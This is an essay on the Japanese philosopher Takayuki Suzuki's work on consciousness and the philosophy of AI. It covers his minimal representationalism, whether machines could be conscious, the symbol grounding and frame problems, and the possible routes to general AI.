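# Takayuki Suzuki on machine minds and living with artificial intelligence

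## Suzuki's career, books and questions about AI

Takayuki Suzuki (鈴木貴之) is a Japanese philosopher of mind and a professor at the University of Tokyo. He writes, mostly in Japanese, about consciousness, the methods of philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). In his work on AI, he keeps asking whether a machine could think as people do and what people should want such machines for.

Much of this work belongs to naturalism, the research programme of explaining everything, including the mind, within the world as natural science describes it. Consciousness is difficult to explain this way. Neuroscientists can expect to find the mechanism that lets someone report seeing a tomato, but explaining why that mechanism comes with a feeling, such as how red the tomato looks to that person, is much harder. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness. As Naoki Usui explains in his review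 of Suzuki's 2015 book, *書評 鈴木貴之著『ぼくらが原子の集まりなら、なぜ痛みや悲しみを感じるのだろう』*, if no amount of detail about neurons could solve it, some part of consciousness lies outside the framework of natural science.

The book Usui reviewed is Suzuki's attempt to solve it. Its title translates roughly as "If we are collections of atoms, why do we feel pain and sadness?" In *What Is It Like to Be a Physicalist?*, Koji Ota (2019) describes the book as a novel physicalist solution, one that holds that everything that exists is physical. Suzuki's theory, minimal representationalism, ties conscious experience to a particular kind of inner representation.

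Before Tokyo, Suzuki taught at Nanzan University. According to *Suzuki Takayuki*, the researcher page of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), he was a lecturer at Nanzan in 2006, later an associate professor and then a professor, and was at Tokyo by 2017. The page lists him as a full professor at Tokyo from 2020, but also as an associate professor until 2021. His funder's papers from 2022 still list him as an associate professor, so 2020 is probably a little early for the promotion.

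Suzuki came to AI late in his career. The NII page lists seventeen research grants, nine of them under his leadership. He used the earliest, in 2006 and 2007, to study the place of values in a naturalist philosophy, with the ethics of neuroscience as his main case. Later grants funded work on consciousness, how people judge free will and responsibility, the foundations of psychiatry, and philosophical method, including whether philosophers can trust their intuitions. The first grant he leads with AI in its title dates from 2026 and funds a three-year project to build a theoretical framework for understanding AI.

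He reached a wider public with *100年後の世界* (*100 Nen Go No Sekai*, "The world in 100 years"), which Kagaku Dojin published in May 2018 and reissued in an enlarged edition in 2025. The book discusses the future of technology and society, using science-fiction films as a starting point. According to the University of Tokyo's page on the 2018 edition, forecasting technology is difficult but worth trying, partly because new technologies may change society in ways nobody has yet experienced. Two books on AI followed. *人工知能とどうつきあうか* ("How to get along with AI", 2023) is a collection of essays he edited on AI as a tool. *人工知能の哲学入門* ("An introduction to the philosophy of AI", 2024) is a textbook on what AI can and cannot do.

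### From written rules to deep learning

Suzuki's reasons for reopening the philosophy of AI depend on how AI itself developed, which he outlines in his preface to *人工知能とどうつきあうか* (2023). Research began in earnest with a 1956 conference at Dartmouth in the United States. For the next three decades, most of it was what Suzuki calls classical AI and others call symbolic AI, in which programs reason over symbols using explicit rules written by programmers. This research was based on a theory that Suzuki describes in an English abstract, *Updating Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Deep Learning*, as the view that thinking is computation, the "formal manipulation of symbols".

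Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's General Problem Solver, the early showpiece of AI, could carry out deductions and solve puzzles. It worked only on problems that someone could recast as a search through possible moves, guided by rules of thumb. A person had to do the recasting, so a good part of the intelligence was still in the person.

Researchers then tried narrower domains. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU moved coloured blocks in a simulated world on command and answered questions about them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge of one field. It used the test results of patients with suspected blood infections to identify the infection and the drugs likely to work. Both attracted a lot of attention, but neither approach scaled up, and funding and interest declined. A SHRDLU for the real world would have needed an endless stock of common sense, which no one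 writes down because everybody knows it.

Two lines of research, machine learning and artificial neural networks, survived the slump. In machine learning, a computer learns from data what a programmer would otherwise have to spell out. Artificial neural networks are modelled roughly on the brain. An input produces a pattern of activity across a layer of simple units, and the network converts this, layer by layer, into an output pattern. In the 1980s such networks already did well at recognising images and producing speech, where symbolic AI had struggled, but computers could simulate only small ones.

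Around 2010 the two lines merged into deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Computers had become fast enough, the internet supplied the data, and researchers had found better ways of training large networks. In 2012 a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

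In 2023, Suzuki thought AI still lacked general intelligence, which he describes as an animal's ability to perceive, decide and act across many kinds of task. The AI systems he saw were each good at a particular task. Most animals cannot do sums or use language, so their intelligence is not literally general. Suzuki remarks that "autonomous intelligence" might be the better term, but he keeps the usual one. His judgement about AI dates from a time when systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer were only just appearing.

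### Why the philosophy of AI needs a version 2.0

Philosophers took an interest in AI from the start, and they often argued that computers could never, in principle, have human-like intelligence. The best-known critic, Hubert Dreyfus, predicted in 1972 that the field would make little further progress. AI researchers argued back, but the debate died down when AI research slowed in the 1990s. In a later abstract, *人工知能の哲学の現在地点* ("Where the philosophy of AI stands now"), Suzuki names the two questions the debate left without a clear answer: whether human-like AI is possible, and what AI can teach people about the human mind.

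A slump in research could not settle either of them. It showed that certain programs had disappointed, which is some evidence for the critics, but weak evidence for a claim about all possible machines. When AI recovered, it used different methods, and most of the old objections were to explicit rules. The frame problem, for instance, is the problem of how a system can take account of what matters in a situation and ignore everything else. Philosophers pressed it against programs that had to work this out from rules, but nobody writes such rules for a deep network. Each old objection therefore needs re-examining to see whether it applies only to written rules or to machines in general.

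Suzuki uses "philosophy of AI 2.0" to mean revisiting the old debates in light of deep learning. His provisional view is that learning from data has overcome a basic difficulty of classical AI, which was that programmers could hardly ever identify the rules and features that a hard task requires. But he thinks the new method works only where there is plenty of training data and the task is not open-ended, and he leaves open whether it can lead to anything like a human mind.

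Attitudes to AI have also reversed since Dreyfus. Suzuki's preface to *人工知能の哲学入門* (Keiso Shobo, 2024) opens with forecasts that Simon and Newell made in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and compose music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. By 1968 none of this was close. But the chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Suzuki concludes that Simon and Newell were rather too optimistic but not very far wrong.

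Dreyfus asked why AI kept failing, and whether some difficulty in principle lay behind the failures. Suzuki, by contrast, is writing at a time when many people think AI will be able to do anything. One of his examples is Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at his own university, who has written that deep learning has already overcome the hardest part of the problem, and that little remains except the role of the body and the handling of symbols. Suzuki asks whether this is true, without assuming that it is false.

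Suzuki also has a more practical reason. In the final report on the research project he led from 2018 to 2022, *人と情報テクノロジーの共生のための人工知能の哲学 2.0 の構築*, he complains that public debate about AI concentrates on urgent, concrete matters, such as the law on self-driving cars, and remote ones, such as superintelligence. He says hardly anyone works on the questions in between: what the in-principle obstacles to general intelligence are, what kinds of AI are feasible soon, and what a society could do with them.

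### What counts as intelligence, and how to study it

Suzuki's working definition in the textbook is that intelligence is the ability to produce behaviour suited to the environment, and AI research is the attempt to make artefacts that have this ability. He uses "intelligence", "thought" and "cognition" interchangeably for it unless the context calls for a distinction.

The definition is loose. Taken literally, it includes a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is cold, so it isn't enough by itself to establish where thinking begins. It has the advantage of not deciding the argument in advance, because it doesn't mention brains, rules or consciousness. Someone who believes that a machine can never be intelligent has to point to something the machine fails to do.

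Suzuki argues that a philosopher who wants to say something meaningful about AI has to study the AI that exists. Otherwise, he warns, one ends up discussing "AI as I conceive of it". He compares this to doing philosophy of physics without learning any physics. For this reason, much of the textbook explains how AI systems work.

The case for this is stronger than the analogy alone suggests, because even specialists lack a full theory of deep learning. A network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any function if that layer has enough units, so it is not obvious why adding layers helps. Statisticians would also expect a model with so many adjustable parts to fit its training examples too closely and do badly on new ones, but deep networks mostly do well. Suzuki infers that the limits of deep learning are not well understood either, and if he is right, philosophers who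 claim to know those limits by reasoning alone are guessing.

Because of this rule, the work dates quickly. In the final report, from early 2022, Suzuki wrote that AI still had trouble holding an everyday conversation naturally enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. In the preface to his textbook, published two years later, he wrote about ChatGPT and how it was in the news every day.

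### The 2018–2022 project

The project behind that report ran from October 2018 to March 2022, with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. Its seven researchers worked in three groups. Suzuki alone made up the group on the philosophy of AI. Koji Tachibana and Ryo Uehara worked on virtue. Masayoshi Someya and three colleagues worked on the extended mind, the idea that a person's thinking happens partly in the body, tools and surroundings as well as in the brain.

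Suzuki used "virtue" in its old philosophical sense, to mean the ability to see a situation rightly, feel about it as one should, and act accordingly. No list of rules captures that ability, and people learn it by imitation and habit. Suzuki thought it closely resembled what builders of general AI are trying to achieve. "Can AI have virtue?" is therefore the project's key question in the official English outline, JST's *Constructing Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0 for the Coexistence of Human Being*. A companion question was whether AI could help people become more virtuous. Tachibana and Uehara concluded that an ability gained with AI's help would count as a virtue only under certain conditions, including that the person can understand and explain the reasons for her actions.

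The members also interviewed philosophers who had argued about AI in the 1980s, and AI researchers such as Hitoshi Matsubara, Hideyuki Nakashima and Yoichiro Miyake of the games company Square Enix. Many of the researchers said that current methods were still far from general intelligence. The veterans recalled that young people from AI, philosophy and psychology used to meet in study groups, which disappeared once AI became a separate specialism.

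The group took longer than planned to learn the technical material. They could not find an AI researcher to teach them, so they read textbooks together on deep learning, AI in general and causal inference. Then the pandemic began, and in his report for fiscal 2020, which has the same title as the final report, Suzuki wrote that a planned workshop with a team from the University of Granada had not taken place and that the project was somewhat behind schedule. By then he had come to think that building tools to extend human intelligence was a more interesting aim for AI research than copying it.

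The project ended without producing the map of concepts in the debate or the chart of possible relations between people and AI that Suzuki had promised. He found that the field of AI lacks a good classification of its own methods, but he could not come up with one. The group never carried out its planned field study of AI in medicine and did little work with younger AI researchers.

In their 2022 evaluation, *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書*, JST's reviewers rated the project's results as real but limited. They noted that the plan to hire a postdoctoral researcher had failed and that too much of the effort had gone into philosophers teaching themselves about AI. They thought the project had sorted the old problems well but had discovered no new ones. They credited it with reviving interest in AI among Japanese philosophers. Two of the thirteen reviewers, Matsubara and the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara,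 had given the project expert advice, so the panel was hardly hostile.

The project's main products were the two AI books, both published after its funding had ended. Keiso Shobo accepted the plans in January 2022 for publication in the spring of 2023. The volume of essays appeared that year, with chapters by members of all three groups in the plan, and the textbook followed in 2024. In his later abstract, Suzuki plans to discuss the question behind the reviewers' complaint about new problems, which is whether present-day AI raises any interesting philosophical problem that the old debates did not contain.

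## Consciousness, and whether a machine could have it

Suzuki's working definition of intelligence leaves consciousness out. A machine could produce behaviour suited to its environment, and so count as intelligent, without feeling anything. Suzuki developed his theory of consciousness with living things in mind, but it also has consequences for whether a machine could feel anything.

### Why a brain state comes with an experience

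In *The Possibility of Alternatives to Materialistic Monism*, a symposium paper written some years after his 2015 book, Suzuki says the hard problem is why brain activity and experience occur together, not merely which activity occurs with which experience. He objects to asking why brain activity "causes" or "produces" an experience, because that wording assumes the two are separate things, which a physicalist may want to deny.

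Two thought experiments make many philosophers doubt that anyone could answer the question. One involves a zombie, a being in the same brain state as a person who sees red, but with no experience of colour. If people can coherently imagine such a being, nothing about the brain state seems to make the experience necessary. The other involves Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything about what the brain does when people see red, but she still doesn't seem to know what seeing red is like. According to the argument, the simplest explanation for this gap is that brain activity and experience are different things.

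Some physicalists accept that the gap in explanation will never close, but attribute it to the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Suzuki, more ambitiously, rejects both arguments and tries to say what experience is by analysing consciousness as a kind of representation and then explaining representation scientifically.

### Minimal representationalism, step by step

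Usui's review lays out the reasoning of the 2015 book, which comes down to five claims:

1. Experience is transparent. Someone who tries to attend to her experience of a tomato finds only the tomato's redness.
2. So felt qualities belong to what an experience represents, and not to the experience itself.
3. Some organisms have intrinsic representations, inner states that stand for something in the world without relying on any other representation. These let an organism act on distant things and sort the world in ways that serve its survival.
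4. To have intrinsic representations is to have conscious experience.
5. The qualities that organisms experience are not reducible to physical properties, but they are still part of the physical world.

The move from transparency to represented qualities changes what a scientist has to look for. Scientists won't find redness inside a brain, but they don't need to if redness belongs to the tomato as the brain represents it. They still have to explain how a brain state can represent a tomato. This looks more manageable, because representing something is a kind of function, and causal relations might account for it. However, Usui notes that philosophers still argue about what exactly transparency is and how it supports theories like Suzuki's.

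The word "intrinsic" separates experiences from things like paintings. A painting of a tomato stands for a tomato only because people see it and take it that way, so it depends on representations in their heads. An animal's inner states stand for things without anyone having to interpret them. Their function is to free the animal from reacting only to what stimulates its sense organs. If an animal can turn light on its retina into an inner state that stands for a distant predator, it can run before the predator arrives. Its cognitive capacity is limited, and it only needs to sort the world roughly into things to flee, eat or ignore, not to copy the predator's physical properties accurately.

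Suzuki's boldest claim is that having such states is all there is to being conscious. Some rival theories require more, such as a thought about one's own inner state. An obvious difficulty is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects they say they cannot see. This looks like representation without experience. Suzuki tests his theory against blindsight, damage to another visual pathway, and priming, in which an unnoticed stimulus affects what people do next. Usui counts these pages among the best in the book. To keep the theory, Suzuki has to hold either that the states behind such responses don't amount to intrinsic representation or that the people have experiences they cannot report.

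The last claim follows from the idea that organisms sort things by usefulness. If they do, the things that look red to a person need not share any one physical property, so redness can't be such a property. Suzuki says redness is nevertheless a new constituent of the physical world, one that appears when an organism with intrinsic representations lives among physical things. Science can explain how that situation arises, and physicalism, as his book defines it, requires only that everything be intelligible within the framework of natural science. Many physicalists would require more, and if physicalism means that every property is physical or reduces to something physical, Suzuki's theory contradicts it.

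### Usui's objection

Usui thinks the premises support a weaker view called figurative projectivism, which holds that experience systematically misrepresents the world. People see tomatoes as red, and this helps them, but no tomato is red. Redness exists only in the content of their experiences.

Both theories locate felt qualities in what experience represents, explain that content by its usefulness to the organism, and accept a gap between the qualities and the physical properties of things. They appear to differ because Suzuki calls the experience of a red tomato correct. He requires a correct experience to be consistent, so that the same object looks the same to one person on different occasions and to other members of the species. He also requires that no other representation would have allowed more adaptive behaviour. But a projectivist can accept both tests as an account of why ordinary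 talk about colour works so well.

The remaining disagreement is over whether redness exists in the world, as Suzuki holds and the projectivist denies. In the book, Suzuki argues that if we leave redness out, we must give up either physicalism or the strong intuition that experience presents properties of things outside us. Usui replies that the argument then rests on the intuition, and that Suzuki seems to have added the new properties ad hoc to protect it. Usui's complaint is that Suzuki needs another premise, not that projectivism is right.

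Ota's critical review suggests that this premise could be the phenomenal principle, which is roughly the idea that if something appears red to someone, then there is something red of which she is aware. With that principle, Suzuki can get from the content of experience to properties in the world. But Ota finds a significant tension between the principle and physicalism. Physicalists have good reason to reject it, since people who hallucinate a red tomato don't bring anything red into existence.

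Suzuki does not appear to have published a reply to Usui. In the later symposium paper, he still presents his book as a direct attempt to solve the hard problem and doesn't discuss projectivism. The objection seems logically right to me only if we set aside Suzuki's intuition about experience, for which he gives no independent argument in the paper.

The dispute has limited bearing on machine consciousness. If Usui is right, Suzuki is wrong about tomatoes, but he could still be right that any being with intrinsic representations is conscious.

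### The case against panpsychism

Other philosophers respond to the hard problem by giving up physicalism. Panpsychists hold that all fundamental things, such as quarks, have mental properties as well as physical ones, and that human consciousness somehow derives from those mental properties. Russellian monism, a version that has recently attracted attention, is also meant to explain causation. Physics describes how particles affect one another, and Russellian monists say that mental properties underlie their power to do so, much as a substance's molecular structure underlies its ability to dissolve in water.

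Suzuki thinks panpsychists end up with the same kind of gap they wanted to avoid. Drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, he raises the combination problem, which is the problem of explaining how tiny minds could add up to one human mind. A desk also consists of countless fundamental things, but it is not a single subject. It is also unclear whether a person sees orange because all her particles do, or because some see yellow and others red. Human colour experience has a structure too, with red opposed to green and blue to yellow, and panpsychists can't say how the experiences of particles would produce it. The zombie argument also applies to panpsychism, since one can imagine a being whose particles have all the same mental properties as a person's but who lacks that person's experiences.

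Suzuki argues that a panpsychist who says human consciousness simply emerges from the smaller minds gives up on explaining it, and that a physicalist could just as well say it emerges from neurons.

He also thinks panpsychism gives consciousness no function. Most people believe that mammals have experiences, and probably many birds, fish and insects, but not plants, rocks or rivers. If that is roughly right, experience is connected with understanding one's surroundings and acting on them, and quarks do neither. This won't persuade a committed panpsychist, who already rejects the common-sense view of rocks. But the argument links consciousness closely to action, as the 2015 book does.

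Suzuki would rather philosophers spent their time on questions that a theory of consciousness has to answer:

- Which beings are conscious?
- What does a given being experience at a given time?
- Why do brain activity and experience correlate?
- When did conscious organisms first evolve?
- When does an individual first become conscious?

He also asks more specific questions. Does a paramecium, a single cell, experience anything? Does the dim corner of a white wall look dark, or does it look white and badly lit? When a sommelier learns to tell wines apart, does the taste of wine change? He admits the answers to some of these questions may be impossible to check. Still, he thinks a theory with no answers to them is not really a theory of consciousness, and he suspects many well-known theories fail this test, including physicalist ones.

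### Four machines

None of Suzuki's examples is a machine, but the question of which beings are conscious plainly covers machines. Applying his theory to them requires inference, and he might not accept the conclusions.

A thermostat meets Suzuki's loose definition of intelligence, but it has no experience because it has no inner state that stands for anything beyond its own sensor. It reacts only to the temperature there, like an organism that responds only to what touches it.

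An image classifier, a network that labels photographs, is a more complicated case. Some of its inner states vary with distant things, such as whether a cat was in front of the camera. But it detects the cat through a photograph, which is itself a representation, and its only response is to produce a label. Its categories also serve the people who trained it, so it probably has no intrinsic representations.

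A language model learns mostly from text. If its inner states represent cats only through what people wrote about them, those states depend on other representations and so are not intrinsic. A defender of machine consciousness could reply that text is just the model's sensory input, as light is for an animal, and that an animal's representations are still intrinsic even though they depend on light. The reply has some force when the model also operates a computer, because it then acts on things and observes the results. But unlike light, which means nothing until an animal uses it, words already have a meaning for the people who wrote them. Whether a system without a body could connect words to the things they describe is a further dispute.

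The strongest candidate is a mobile robot. Suppose one maps a building with its cameras, steers around a staircase before reaching it, and heads for its charger when the battery runs low. Its map represents distant things and guides how it responds to them. It sorts its surroundings into floor, obstacle and charger, roughly the categories it needs to keep running. If Suzuki's theory applies to anything with states like these, it implies that the robot is conscious, however faintly. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory, since such robots are fairly simple and nothing about them suggests an inner life.

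### Does survival rule machines out?

Suzuki could avoid this result by insisting that only a living thing's need to survive can make a representation intrinsic. A robot can break, but it isn't alive and doesn't have to keep itself alive, so on this view no present-day robot has intrinsic representations.

However, survival may matter in the theory only because it supplies a standard by which an inner state can be right or wrong, and a robot's task might supply one too. But people choose the task, so the standard may belong to them and not to the robot. Suzuki's symposium paper slightly supports the more permissive reading. In it he says that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can say which beings are conscious by pointing to a certain kind of mechanism between sensory input and behaviour. He doesn't say that the mechanism has to be alive. But he offers the functionalist's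 answer as an example of a systematic one, without claiming that it is correct, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about robots.

Biological naturalists hold that only living things can be conscious. In their survey, *New Biological Naturalism on Consciousness* (2024), Yasushi Ogusa and Takuya Niikawa trace the approach to the philosopher John Searle. Its recent defenders hold that consciousness depends on neurobiological processes rather than on information or functions that a non-living system could also have. They date the origin of consciousness to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when predators and prey were driving each other to evolve better senses and faster movement. This is close to Suzuki's example of an animal that flees a distant predator.

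Two of these naturalists, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, propose an open-ended kind of learning as the sign that an animal is conscious. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features, such as yellow and black coloring, a buzz and a distinctive smell, means food or harm, and can quickly revise what it learned when circumstances change. Ginsburg and Jablonka limit their claim to living systems, so learning this way would not show that a robot is conscious, and an unconscious robot that did so would not refute them.

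In *The Evolutionary Origins of Consciousness* (2022), Suzuki examines another version of the approach, by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who explain consciousness by layers of neurons that build maps of the animal's surroundings. He concludes that they don't seem to have a new and plausible solution to the hard problem, though he still considers evolutionary origins one of the most promising ways to bring consciousness within natural science. An evolutionary story doesn't by itself exclude machines, since wings evolved in animals and aeroplanes can still fly. To exclude machines, biological naturalists need to show that consciousness is more like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything, than like flight.

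Recent assessments of AI systems suggest that nobody can settle this yet. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) examines ten features that might be essential to consciousness and is sceptical of the arguments on both sides. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks there is currently no reliable way to test a machine for consciousness. According to Hayadan's *We may never know if artificial intelligence is conscious, says Cambridge philosopher*, he also warns that the uncertainty could become a tool for hype and branding. With Suzuki's theory, an investigator would at least know what to look for, but the theory's conclusion about the robot is only as reliable as the claim that intrinsic representation is enough for experience.

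### Would a conscious machine matter morally?

Suzuki does not appear to have said directly whether a machine could have moral status, that is, whether people could wrong it. The ethical problems he lists in his 2023 preface all concern what AI might do to people. He asks, for instance, who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes and whether a hiring algorithm will disadvantage women and minorities. In his English summary of *100年後の世界*, he asks whether technologies such as AI and robots will make people happier, but doesn't discuss the robots' welfare.

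Suzuki's theory of consciousness couldn't settle the matter alone, because it is about which beings have experiences, not what anyone owes them. Drawing a moral conclusion from it requires a moral premise, such as that all conscious beings count morally. According to the entry on AI consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people think consciousness has great ethical significance, but Suzuki's theory gives no reason to agree with them.

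A more common premise, which Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer applied to animals, is that a being counts morally if it can suffer. Suffering is harder to show in the robot, because even if it experiences the staircase as something to avoid, it might not mind falling down it. Feinberg and Mallatt treat awareness of one's surroundings and feelings of good and bad as different kinds of consciousness, involving different neural circuits. Showing that the robot could suffer would require an account of feeling as well as Suzuki's account of representation.

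Some ethicists think this is the wrong method. Jiro Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論*, surveys the relational approach of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who base a robot's moral status on how people encounter and live with it. Coeckelbergh points out that people don't demand proof of consciousness before treating each other decently. They respond to how others look and behave, and he sees no reason to ask more of robots. John Danaher, who is sympathetic to this approach, argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should give it the same status.

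The approach has the advantage of not requiring a solution to the hard problem first. But Inohara doubts that people can use it to work out what they ought to do. Most people don't treat robots as they treat each other, and if some begin to, the approach offers no clear way to decide which side is right. He compares this to the dispute over factory farming, where people's dealings with the same animals lead them to opposite conclusions. Also, if a machine could suffer while looking like a filing cabinet, anyone who went by appearances could easily miss its suffering. The only way to find out would be to use a theory of which beings are conscious, of the kind Suzuki is after.

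## Whether machines can think

Suzuki's textbook on AI contrasts Simon and Newell's optimistic forecasts of 1958 with Dreyfus's pessimistic forecast of 1972. Dreyfus argued that anyone who looked at how people actually behave, without the assumptions of traditional philosophy, would find that every kind of intelligent behaviour involves abilities nobody can program.

Since Suzuki wrote about Simon and Newell's four forecasts, AI systems have proved major theorems. Two of the forecasts, those about chess and mathematics, have now come true, both decades late. This doesn't directly refute Dreyfus, because he was writing about programs with rules written by people, and the systems that now prove theorems learned mostly from data.

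### Understanding what words mean

In the final report on his 2018–2022 project, Suzuki reduces the old debate to two problems: how a machine could understand meaning, and how it could tell what is relevant.

The best-known argument about meaning is John Searle's Chinese Room. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to send back. His answers are good enough that the people outside think he knows Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program, since it does no more than the man does.

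Suzuki sets this argument aside for two reasons. Searle takes for granted that rules about symbols could produce natural conversation, which was far from obvious. He also concludes that real understanding depends on biological features of the brain, and many philosophers disagree. (Searle did allow that something other than a brain might have the right causal powers.)

Suzuki thinks the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad found the real difficulty, which Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. People have bodies, so they can pick up an apple and eat it. A computer that has only definitions of "apple" in terms of other words is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad's version is more useful than Searle's because it identifies something engineers might be able to supply, such as a camera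 or a hand. It also resembles Suzuki's own requirement that an intrinsic representation not depend on other representations.

In 2022, meaning was still a practical problem for AI. Suzuki's example is Todai Robot, a Japanese system built to take university entrance examinations, which had trouble with some of the questions about conversations. But he also found two results in deep learning that complicate Harnad's argument:

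- In networks that recognise images, the deeper layers come to represent abstract features such as "dog" and "cat". Nobody gives the network a definition of either, so it may be acquiring concepts without one.
- In machine translation, it helps if a network forms an inner representation that stands between the two languages. This suggests that a network can represent meaning without definitions, although the individual word turns out not to be a very important unit.

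The translation result is harder to interpret because a translation network has only text to work from, while an image network at least has pictures of dogs. Suzuki suggests that understanding meaning may not require grounding after all, or that translation, and even language use in general, may depend less on the meanings of words than people assume. He doesn't choose between these explanations.

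Language models have since made the choice more pressing. They hold natural conversations, which removes Suzuki's first reason for setting Searle aside. A model's answer comes from a very long series of additions and multiplications, which the man in the room could in principle do by hand, so Searle's argument now applies to machines that exist. The man's rulebook would differ from the one Searle imagined, since no Chinese speaker wrote it, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's conclusion about brains doesn't follow from this, because the whole system might understand something that the man does not.

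Good conversation alone isn't enough to decide between Suzuki's two possibilities, because we would expect it under either one. JST's reviewers were similarly cautious in 2022. They thought deep learning might partly overcome the problems of meaning and relevance, but considered real understanding still an open question.

### Knowing what matters

The problem of relevance is better known as the frame problem. Suzuki's example is a self-driving car at a green light. The car should go unless an ambulance is coming from the right. A programmer can easily add a rule about ambulances, but the rule needs exceptions for when the ambulance has parked or a police officer is waving the car through. Those exceptions have exceptions of their own, and Suzuki doubts that anyone could write rules for them all. The car also has to ignore nearly everything else it detects, and it can't do this by checking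 every fact in turn, because it would never finish.

Suzuki noticed that philosophers who had never worked on AI had described much the same difficulty. Some of them say that no set of explicit rules captures beauty, rationality, or virtue, a feature called uncodifiability.

Suzuki says it arises partly because the effect of each part depends on the others. A use of colour that makes one painting beautiful may spoil another with a different subject, so a critic can't judge a painting by adding up the merits of its parts.

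As an invented example, suppose that a painting's beauty is 2*w* + *s* − 4*ws*, where *w* is 1 if the painting has warm colours and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* is 1 if its subject is sombre and 0 if it isn't.

| Painting | *w* | *s* | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool colours, cheerful subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm colours, cheerful subject | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cool colours, sombre subject | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm colours, sombre subject | 1 | 1 | −1 |

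Warm colours add 2 to the cheerful painting's score and subtract 2 from the sombre one's. A critic who always awarded the same number of points for warmth would therefore get at least one of them wrong. The effect of warmth changes because the last term in the formula, −4*ws*, counts only when a painting is both warm and sombre. Similarly, the green light is a reason to go unless there is also an ambulance.

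A neural network can learn a term like this. Suppose one unit in its middle layer computes *w* + *s* − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Of the four paintings, only the warm, sombre one activates the unit, and a connection of strength −4 to the output produces the drop. Thirty yes-or-no features instead of two would allow more than a billion possible paintings, and the features might interact in large groups. Nobody could write down all those interactions, but Suzuki thinks a deep network might approximate them.

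He also suggests a way for a computer to estimate a painting's beauty without a formula. The computer could place paintings in a space with a dimension for each aspect, such as subject, composition and colour, so that similar paintings lie close together. It could then score a new painting by how beautiful people found its neighbours. If people disliked earlier warm, sombre pictures, it would give the next one a low score.

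Suzuki has two doubts about these ideas. The first is that they may work only within a single domain. A rational decision can involve logic, economic advantage and moral rightness at once, and a model that evaluates each of these well might still be unable to weigh them against one another. The second is that questions of beauty and goodness may have no fixed answers for a model to learn, because people revise their standards when they meet new works and new cases. For instance, a network trained on the paintings that French critics admired in 1860 would probably have rated the Impressionists poorly.

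A philosopher who believes that no rule of any length could capture beauty could go further and say that Suzuki has replaced this claim with a weaker one. The formula in the example is an explicit rule, so beauty in that tiny world is codifiable, though not by adding up points. A trained network is also a fixed procedure, though a very long one. If uncodifiability comes down to complicated interactions, it limits what people can write rather than what rules can capture. Suzuki's second doubt partly answers this objection, since a fixed procedure can't keep up with changing standards unless people keep training it.

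Both old problems raise the question of whether a machine needs a body. Harnad wanted machines to be able to touch what they talk about. Dreyfus thought that people acquire common sense by acting in the world with a body, and that this is how they know what matters. Suzuki complains that philosophers never explained in any detail how having a body solves either problem, and he leaves open whether a body is necessary. Language models count against Dreyfus because they have acquired a good deal of common sense mostly from text, so either people write down more of it than they think or a model can work out the rest.

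### From specialised systems to general intelligence

Early AI researchers assumed that human and artificial intelligence run on the same basic principles, so they expected a program that could do a task to also explain how people do it. Suzuki treats building capable programs and explaining human thought as separate aims. A specialised system can be useful without being a step towards general intelligence, and a system of either type could work quite differently from a brain.

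Deep networks differ from brains in how many layers they have, how their connections are adjusted, and how many of those connections loop back. They also need a different number of examples to learn something, and they make different mistakes. In *The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning* (2021), Suzuki says the success of deep networks seems to support connectionism, the theory that thinking is the activity of many simple connected units. But he doesn't find this conclusive, because several features of human cognition remain unexplained. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a more optimistic assessment, crediting deep networks with major progress in overcoming the limits of older connectionist models. The two views are compatible, since a network could do what people do without doing it the same way.

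Suzuki mainly contrasts AI with animals. Evolution gave animals limited brains and many different problems to solve. They rarely find the ideal solution, but they find one that is good enough given their limits, which is known as bounded rationality. Animal intelligence was general from the start, and it became more complex as evolution improved both its range and its performance on particular tasks. Much of the AI Suzuki described in 2022 had instead developed to do one task better than any person and nothing else.

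This suggests several routes to general AI. Engineers could copy evolution by building a simple machine that looks after itself and then gradually making it more complex. They could also start with a specialised system and widen the range of tasks it can do, or join many specialised systems together. Suzuki points out that the last two have no precedent in nature, so nobody should assume they will work.

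It was also uncertain which techniques would make a system more general. Suzuki argued in a 2019 talk that deep learning could lead to general intelligence only with additions such as transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, and meta-learning, in which it gets better at learning. Many AI researchers also thought that neural networks would have to be combined with symbolic AI, but Suzuki noted in 2023 that it wasn't clear how.

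Suzuki saw no clear route to general AI, but he never claimed it was impossible. Language models turned out to be a partial route that doesn't quite match any on his list. Their developers began with a single task, predicting the next word, and trained the models to do it on text about almost every subject. Predicting the next word of a proof, a recipe or a quarrel takes some knowledge of each. Of the routes he listed, this is closest to broadening a specialised system, but most of the breadth came from the data rather than from adding tasks one at a time.

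### How his judgements have held up

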